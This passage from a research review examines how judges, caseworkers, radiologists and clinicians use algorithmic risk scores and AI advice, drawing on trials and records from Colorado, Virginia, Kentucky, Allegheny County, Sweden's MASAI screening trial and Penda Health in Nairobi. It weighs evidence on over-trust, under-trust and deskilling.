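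The Northampton staff responded to high scores, whereas the Colorado teams used their scores to choose among children at every level. Northampton's result is harder to interpret as a gain for children. People may make fewer reports about a child in foster care simply because the child no longer lives with the family they were reporting. Taking a child from home is also a grave step, so a fall in reports doesn't show that the extra placements were right.

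According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman found that discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but it lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children's later welfare. The pandemic disrupted the trial. Teams were also randomly assigned the score by the day, so a family could switch groups with each new report. With an even split, a family reported three times would have a seven-in-eight chance of meeting a team with the score at least once, so few frequently reported families would have stayed in the comparison group throughout.

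### Why a score might help caseworkers and not a bail judge

The trials' results may differ partly because of what each one measured. Grimon and Mills had hospital records from outside the agency. If they had relied on removals and new reports, as an agency normally would, they would have found no significant effect. Dane County's researchers had only arrests, missed hearings, jail days and similar court data, so they could not have seen a benefit elsewhere, such as in a defendant's job or health.

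That can't be the whole explanation, because the bail score was meant to reduce crime and missed hearings. A better explanation is that cash bail can achieve less than an investigation. If cash bail changes the behaviour of only one person in 20, choosing the right people for it prevents little crime. An investigation can uncover an injury or lead to help for the family, and the Colorado results suggest that sending investigators to the right homes protects children. This explains why outcomes didn't improve in Dane County, but not why the judge got no measurably better at telling who would be arrested.

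The difference in results more likely comes from how much each tool had to summarise than from whether it supplied new facts. Colorado's workers could already look up nearly everything their tool used, and the PSA also summarises existing records. Both tools leave out most of what is new about a case, so judges and social workers both had something to add. But a judge can read nine facts about one defendant in a minute, while a social worker may have to piece together years of reports about several children and adults, so a summary is more useful to the social worker. The concentration of benefits in difficult cases fits this explanation.

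The Colorado teams didn't finish sooner or investigate more families with the tool, which suggests that it didn't help mainly by cutting their workload. Grimon and Mills suspect that the teams spent less of their time searching and more of it thinking, but nobody timed those activities. The shorter discussions in Douglas County show that a score can save time, but we can't tell from the trial whether that helped children.

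Team discussion is the most interesting possibility for designers of such systems. In Colorado, a worker who wanted to dismiss or act on a score of 20 had to persuade about four colleagues who had heard the same call. One of them might know the family or notice that the score reflected an old problem. A judge can follow or reject a recommendation without convincing anyone. The Colorado tool also gave the team a score but no recommended decision, so disagreeing with it didn't mean defying an instruction.

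The evidence that discussion made the difference is weak. Teams made the decisions in both groups of the Colorado trial, so the trial can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the score. Larger teams appeared to benefit more, but the difference in harm to children could have been due to chance. They did narrow some gaps between groups of children more, though the agency had not assigned team sizes at random. Douglas County also used teams, with no detectable benefit to children. To test the effect of discussion, an agency would have to randomly assign workers to use the same score either alone or in teams.

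## Trials and follow-up studies in working clinics

Doctors in a working clinic see far less disease than the participants in most experiments, have less time for each case, and may use the same tool for months. Studies of real patients show how people use a tool under those conditions, but seldom whether a particular decision to follow or ignore it was right.

### One radiologist or two

Sweden's public breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, tested whether AI risk scores could be used to select the scans that needed a second reader. The trial randomly assigned each woman's scan to standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only scans scoring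 10, about 7% of the total, had a second reader.

Radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues wanted to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected a low score to make radiologists less ready to suspect cancer, reducing false alarms, and a high score to make them more ready, reducing missed cancers. The German software described earlier instead tries to limit this bias by delaying its alerts.

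The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, according to Sánchez, and found more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

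| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are the best test of over-trust here, because they could include cancers that a radiologist missed after seeing a low score. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That is within the limit they set, but it doesn't show that AI prevented any interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as a 12% reduction.

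The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 75 more cancers with AI, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If both groups had the same number of cancers at the start, most of the other 60 or so would otherwise have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding these cancers years early may save lives if they are dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment if they would never have caused trouble.

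Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (those that have not invaded the surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without it. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous. However, an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small and invasive, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

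Lång and colleagues concluded from data on the first 80,000 women that the software had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. This is weak evidence, because removing the second reader tends to reduce false alarms, so the software could have prompted extra ones without changing the total.

The recall figures are better evidence that the radiologists didn't simply obey the software. Of the 490 women whose scans it flagged as riskiest, the radiologists recalled only 189, and 136 of those had cancer. The analysis came too early to show how many of the other 301 had cancer. The trial also tested the score, the marks and the reduced staffing as one package, so it can't show how radiologists would have read the same scans without seeing the score.

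### Thousands of normal scans

Among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. Among scans scoring 10, they found one in 14. Lång and colleagues assume a reading speed of 50 scans an hour. At that speed, a radiologist who read only scans scoring 1 to 7 would find a cancer about once every 100 hours.

A radiologist who cleared every low-scoring scan without looking would be right well over 99% of the time, but would miss all six cancers. Overall accuracy therefore gives almost no indication of whether someone is still checking. Planted errors remind participants in experiments to stay alert, but radiologists in a screening programme rarely get such reminders. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once studies have shown the software to be safe. A trial that enrolled women for 20 months may have ended too soon to detect that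 growth.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health is a private provider of primary care in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. While the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to the language model GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can then override by leaving the plan unchanged.

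In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool about his raised heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a defect. She finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful and few wrong.

Her colleagues did not always act on the warnings. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers. For the other officers, the software ran invisibly, so the researchers knew when a warning would have appeared. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. At first, officers who could see the warnings fixed hardly any more of the problems than those who couldn't, and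 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red warning unresolved.

Part of the cause was timing rather than trust. The system had become slow, so warnings arrived late, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached officers to write notes before taking the next step. It also chose a strong performer at each clinic to help colleagues, discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care, and showed officers how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with other people's.

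The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda made many of these changes at about the same time, so the study can't show which of them worked. Towards the end, the officers who left the most warnings unresolved began leaving more of them unresolved again.

Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool reviewed a sample of the notes. They found that after the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month the differences had been 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance.

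The reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, so about a third of the unresolved warnings may have been harmless to ignore. They also found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green signal, even though the tool had passed the treatment plan. These figures are rough, because two doctors who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. But they suggest that judging staff by how many warnings they clear is risky, since an officer who learns to work towards a green signal may stop checking once it appears.

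### Good advice that officers rejected

A randomised trial began at Penda four days after the first study ended, this time without added incentives to use the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report results for 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

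Officers rejected 232 pieces of advice. Only 82 pieces in total got a neutral or worse rating, so at least 150 of the rejected pieces were sound. That looks like under-trust, although some officers may have dismissed a warning without reading it. Most of the unjustified responses were not rejections, so an override rate that counted only rejections would have left most of them out. Even if all 232 rejections were unjustified, the other 484 unjustified responses came from officers who had fully or partly followed the advice.

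Experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group, but there was no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could also be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher). Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease, which leaves out that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

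Because the outcomes are rare, answering such questions requires very large trials. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda also audits its clinics and gives staff regular feedback, which may have left less room for improvement than in a typical public clinic. But staff in a public clinic without that support might ignore more of the AI's warnings.

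### The emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

AI Consult checked every visit automatically, whereas doctors had to choose to open SHAKED, an emergency department tool built on several language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of SHAKED published in *Nature Medicine*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy hospital, only one of which had the tool.

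Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. Yet use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. If the odds kept falling at that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

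Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue could plausibly explain the fall within each shift, though so could a fuller waiting room. It doesn't explain the fall over the course of the study well, unless the shifts were getting longer. That fall may have occurred because the novelty wore off, or because doctors found that the tool seldom gave them new information.

Doctors also used the tool selectively. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they opened it where they expected it to help. In other cases, they may have trusted the tool to give appropriate advice but doubted that the advice would be useful enough to justify the time.

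Patients stayed for 4.9 hours in both units, but doctors used the tool so little that the study was a poor test of how much it could have helped. Most laboratory experiments show every participant the advice, so they would not have revealed that doctors rarely opened the tool.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the video. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then used it only on some dates. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

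*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews findings on 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before it was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the software caused the whole fall, it led them to miss adenomas in about six more patients per 100 unaided colonoscopies.

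But the two periods may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Zhou adds that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find.

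The patients differed too, but not every difference helps explain the fall. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. Men were more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The most puzzling figure is the 25.3% detection rate with the software switched on, reported in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. It is lower than the rate the doctors achieved before they had the software. A rise would have been expected, since Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with such software and 36.7% without it. The Polish data fit two explanations. The doctors may have become worse at searching, with the software making up only half of the loss, or a heavier workload may have reduced detection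 on every list, with or without AI.

Even if the software did cause the fall, a change of habit is a more likely explanation than a loss of skill. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. In an eye-tracking study that Zhou mentions, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the video when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for a marker may search less actively when there isn't one, and might recover quickly after some practice.

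van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors practise less of what the software does well and turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe as long as doctors can still cope when the software fails or misleads them, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. However, they treat the Polish study as proof that reallocation is already happening, even though nobody measured where the doctors' attention went. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as hypothesis-generating.

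If the effect is real, the trials that showed a benefit from AI may have overstated it, because doctors who had grown used to the software may have performed worse than usual without it. The same could apply to MASAI, where radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. Assigning doctors, instead of patients, to work with or without the software for several months would avoid this problem.

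Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a Japanese observational study a reassuring signal. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in public hospitals for American military veterans. Detection was higher with AI whatever the doctor's skill. This measures how doctors perform with the software on, which matters more to patients than how they perform without it, as long as the software is always available and working.

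Penda's officers seem to have learned from their tool. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the notes produced a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult and hardly changed among the others. The timing of the help may matter, since AI Consult explains what is wrong after the officer has written something down, whereas colonoscopy software can point to a growth before the doctor has found it. But Penda did not test how the officers would do with the tool switched off, and some of them may only have learned what the tool checks for in their notes.

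## Records of judges and caseworkers using risk scores

Virginia's courts began using a risk score at sentencing statewide in 2002, and researchers traced its use through records from the next 15 years, a far longer period than the court and clinic trials covered. Such records show how people use a tool once it has become routine. But nobody chose at random which cases would have a score, so to measure its effect, researchers have to find a rule or an accident that led courts to treat similar cases differently.

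### A cutoff in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to identify the least risky of them. Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges used the score in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019).

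A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet on people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. It gives points for factors including age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total falls below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge can then divert the person, which means probation instead of jail, or probation or a short jail term instead of prison. Judges must explain in writing why they depart from the state's sentencing guidelines, but they could ignore the tick without giving a reason, because it only adds diversion to the sentences the guidelines allow.

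People who score just below the cutoff are almost the same as people who score just above it, but only those below it get the tick. If sentences change abruptly at the cutoff, the tick is probably the reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, would fail if staff adjusted the points to get certain people under the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of that, since age, offence and criminal record didn't change abruptly there.

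People who scored just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they diverted only 44% of the people it covered. They also diverted 16% of those who scored too high for it.

Judges weren't solely responsible for these results. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and a prosecutor may already have agreed a sentence with the defence. Staff were less likely to fill in the worksheet in those cases.

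To measure the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after its introduction. Incarceration of eligible offenders did not fall. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. The state had designed the tick only to make sentences lighter, but judges seemed to treat its absence as a warning.

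There was no clear fall in reoffending, although shifting prison time towards riskier people should have reduced crime. In the main estimate, the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. Other measures showed no change or a slight fall.

The score's influence also faded. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-scoring offenders in the early years and 35% to 40% in the later ones. Training and novelty may have boosted use at first, or judges may have tried the score and found it unhelpful. One judge, speaking to researchers, compared using it to going to a psychic. In a statewide survey, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

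### Leniency towards young offenders

Youth counts heavily against a defendant in Virginia's risk score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds only 9. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and may grow out of crime.

Judges continued to be more lenient towards young defendants after the risk score was introduced. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people.

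Judges could have made these overrides because they had better information about risk. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building a second prediction model, and found no sign that judges departed from the official score when the second model disagreed with it. Their model used only recorded facts, so it could not detect when a judge had learned something useful in court. Still, the leniency towards young people, women and the unemployed looks more like mercy than an attempt to predict risk.

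The researchers then simulated full compliance, in which everyone below the cutoff avoided jail and everyone above it got a sentence based only on the score and the guidelines. Defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. The actual increase after the score was introduced was 4 points. Their sentences would have grown by about half relative to older defendants' (the working paper gives both 45% and 53%), but actually grew by 12%.

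In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation suggests that it would also have slightly increased reoffending.

A judge may accept the prediction about a 19-year-old and still think prison would be unjust, so this leniency doesn't necessarily show too little trust in the score. The leniency does help explain why reoffending didn't fall, because judges were unwilling to act on age, one of the score's best predictors.

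Stevenson and Doleac tested two other explanations. One was that prison made people more likely to commit crimes later, in which case locking up riskier people might not reduce crime overall. But people just above the cutoff, who got harsher sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven.

The second possibility was that the score predicted badly. It explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, so it was a poor guide to any one person, though it could still separate groups. Among people who avoided jail, the tenth rated riskiest reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth rated safest. A more complex model did no better. Nobody knows how much of this difference in risk judges could already see for themselves.

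Across the state, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences did not clearly change. In courts where the score seemed to influence judges most, however, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white.

### Recommendations that share the blame

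Virginia has a separate risk score for sex offenders, which can only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after it was introduced. Judges were harsher towards people with high scores, but their leniency towards people with low scores outweighed this.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores gave judges political cover. Several judges told them that it was easier to release someone when they could point to a low score as a second opinion. It's less likely that judges were responding to new information, because the score only ranks offenders against each other and doesn't give any offender's chance of reoffending.

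Kentucky's bail records allow a more direct test of this idea. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

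After the change, lenient bail decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with the trend for high-risk cases. The recommendation did not cause all of this increase, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring.

Albright estimated how often judges were already using the risk label by looking at bail decisions around the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation does not, so a jump in bail decisions at that point shows that judges are using the label. By this measure, judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

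A second check was limited to people facing minor charges who had no pending cases, earlier convictions or missed court dates. Any judge could already see that they were low-risk, so the label added no information. The rate of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright attributes this to judges' fear of blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Here, though, the recommendation encouraged release, because if a released defendant committed a crime, some of the blame would fall on whoever designed the recommendation.

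The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Judges might also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or followed it to save time.

In another version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation also unintentionally widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

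Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally gave workers on its child-protection hotline false risk scores about real children, which no agency could ethically do as an experiment. A software fault replaced some facts about families with zeros, so many of the scores were wrong, usually too low. The county fixed the fault in February 2019. The call workers didn't know about it until then, but they could still look up the correct records.

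De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the correct scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 out of 20, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher and in about 30% of the other cases.

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same score range.

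It is less certain that the workers noticed a mistake. They may have sent an investigator because the caller's account or the family's file worried them, regardless of the score. The fault also affected some kinds of cases more than others, so families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score.

But the workers did take the tool into account. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that after the tool was introduced, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% among cases whose correct score put them in the highest-risk group, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

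Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The most serious cases carried a flag that required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those wrongly flagged. Workers were evidently somewhat able to recognise wrong flags, but still acted on most of them.

The later paper compared wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged cases. The flagged cases appeared more likely to be investigated, and those investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. This suggests that wrong flags sent investigators to some families who didn't need a visit. However, only 41 cases were wrongly flagged, and the evidence did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Even if the effect is real, workers may not have believed the flags, because they also had to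 persuade a supervisor before dropping a flagged case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the workers did well because many had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, workers hired later might rely on it more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior workers, who had screened calls before and after the tool was introduced, with 16 junior workers, who had started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff.

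Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely. Among otherwise similar cases, a 10-point higher score went with an 8-point rise in the chance of an investigation for senior workers and an 11-point rise for junior workers. Senior workers sent investigators more often at every score, though supervisors may have given them more complex cases.

Experience made no clear difference to how workers dealt with wrong scores. Outside the flagged cases, senior workers investigated about 14 more cases per 100 when the score was too low than when it was correct. The increase was about 15 per 100 for junior workers and 14 for temporary staff. When the score was too high, all three groups investigated about as often as when it was correct.

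That is mildly reassuring about newer staff, but they had worked with the tool for less than two years, alongside colleagues who remembered how to manage without it. The study can't show what would happen once those colleagues had all left.

The workers' decisions also produced a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated only the highest-scoring cases, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. The actual figures were 62% and 53%. The workers did not seem to treat the score differently according to race. In Kentucky, by contrast, an earlier version of Albright's study found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. The smaller gap in Allegheny doesn't show that the workers' decisions were more accurate, because nobody knows what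 happened to every child whose case they dropped.

### Most judges' overrides did harm

A person who corrects some bad scores can still do more harm than good by overriding too many good ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using bail records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, but they frequently override the recommendation. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again), so mercy justifies an override less than it did in Virginia.

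Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Comparing raw misconduct rates would make harsh judges look better, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and the researchers used this to estimate how the low-scoring defendants who had stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

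Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested. A more lenient judge, who sees the same mix of people, releases 90%, and the misconduct rate is 13%. Extending the trend to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the algorithm. If the judge who released 70% of all defendants had a misconduct rate of 16%, that judge's overrides added 2 percentage points.

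On average, the city's judges added 2.4 points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Roughly another 20% therefore chose better than chance but still made outcomes worse, because what they knew was less useful than the information in the score they were rejecting.

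The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm but were hard to identify. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, for defendants with similar records, and were no more experienced. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### What the better judges noticed

Angelova and colleagues examined whether the better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't use. They trained a new model to predict each group's decisions from the information that both the judges and the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they made good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than their model, and the extra information seems to have distracted them.

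Case reports gave some clues about what each group of judges was responding to. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

Weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

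The weaker judges also used money bail more, which may have kept some safe defendants in jail because they couldn't pay and let some dangerous ones out because they could. The better judges more often required addiction treatment or counselling. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

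Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so these clues come from a better group of only about six. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to focus on the facts that the better ones used, but it is unknown whether this would work. Good judges may also be better at interpreting a mental health problem, and others wouldn't learn that skill from a list of things to look for.

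### Why Dane County looked different

The Dane County trial seems to contradict these results. There, following the Public Safety Assessment would have led to clearly more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, without clearly reducing the number of released people who were later arrested.

Much of the difference may come from how the researchers compared judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm or the judge ranked defendants by risk more accurately. The Dane County researchers tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, including its cutoff. The tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%.

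Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released, and a risk-scoring tool ranks them by risk slightly better than the judge does.

| | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released and offend | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool, detaining as many people as the judge | 25 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Tool, using its own stricter cutoff | 37 | 22 | 10 | 32 |

The tool does better than the judge when both detain 25 people, but worse when it uses its own cutoff. Two research teams could therefore disagree about whether the judge should have followed the tool, and each would be correct about the comparison it had made.

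The cutoff is probably only part of the explanation. A stricter tool should at least have prevented some crimes, but there was no clear sign that the one in Dane County would have. That tool may have ranked people poorly, as the trial's final report suggests. The mid-Atlantic city used a different, long-established tool, which may have suited its defendants better.

The choice of judges could matter just as much, since the interim Dane County data came from a single judge. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, a judge picked at random would have had about a one-in-ten chance of outperforming the algorithm, so finding one good judge elsewhere is not very surprising.

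Differences in the outcomes measured seem less important. The Dane County comparison counted arrests for new crimes, whereas Angelova and colleagues also counted missed court dates but got similar results when they counted only new crimes. The decisions also differed slightly, since some people in Dane County paid cash bail and went home.

The Dane County comparison needed few assumptions but left a wide range of possible answers. Angelova and colleagues got a more precise answer, but had to estimate how people whom even lenient judges had detained would have behaved if released. They reached similar conclusions with several estimation methods, including one that gave only upper and lower limits.

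It would help to reanalyse the Dane County data using a cutoff at which the tool recommends cash bail as often as the judge set it. If the judge still did better, the two studies' results would have to differ because of their tools, judges or methods. For now, the mid-Atlantic results are better evidence of how often judges' overrides go wrong, because they cover many judges. They don't show whether judges would do better without the score, since every judge in the study had it. The Dane County trial was designed to answer that question.

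### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk scores or use them as mental shortcuts. They point to the frequent overrides and to the score's declining influence in Virginia. They think this should ease legal scholars' fears of automation bias, and cite Romeo and Conti (2025) and Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024) as examples of those fears.

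Judges don't follow risk scores blindly. In one mid-Atlantic city, too little trust looks like the bigger problem, since most judges would have made better decisions if they had overridden the algorithm less often.

But judges who often override recommendations may still rely too much on the ones they accept. The Kentucky results also show that a recommendation can change many decisions without telling judges anything new about the defendant. A badly chosen recommendation could therefore do a lot of damage, whether or not this counts as over-trust.

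The fear may be more justified for officials who have less independence than judges. Albright cites a study by Hausman of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities stopped the agency's risk tool from recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

The most direct evidence on how judges treat wrong advice comes from Maryland, where staff sometimes miscalculated the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. Shawn Bushway and colleagues used those mistakes to see whether judges followed the wrong figure. As Fogliato and colleagues summarise the results, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but became more lenient towards violent offenders when the recommendation was mistakenly low. Staff made these errors on a paper worksheet, without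 prediction software. A defendant would have had reason to challenge a recommendation that was too high but not one that was too low, which may partly explain the difference.

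## Interviews, recorded meetings and mock juries

Court and agency records show which recommendations people overrode, but rarely why. Researchers have looked for the reasons by interviewing judges and doctors, recording caseworkers' meetings and testing how mock jurors treat a doctor who disagreed with AI.

### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In July 2020 Pennsylvania's courts began using a risk score meant to help judges identify people who could get an alternative to prison. Software calculates the score from facts such as age, gender and criminal record, but the judge never sees it. If the defendant's risk is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a report on the person's background. Otherwise the box reads "NA".

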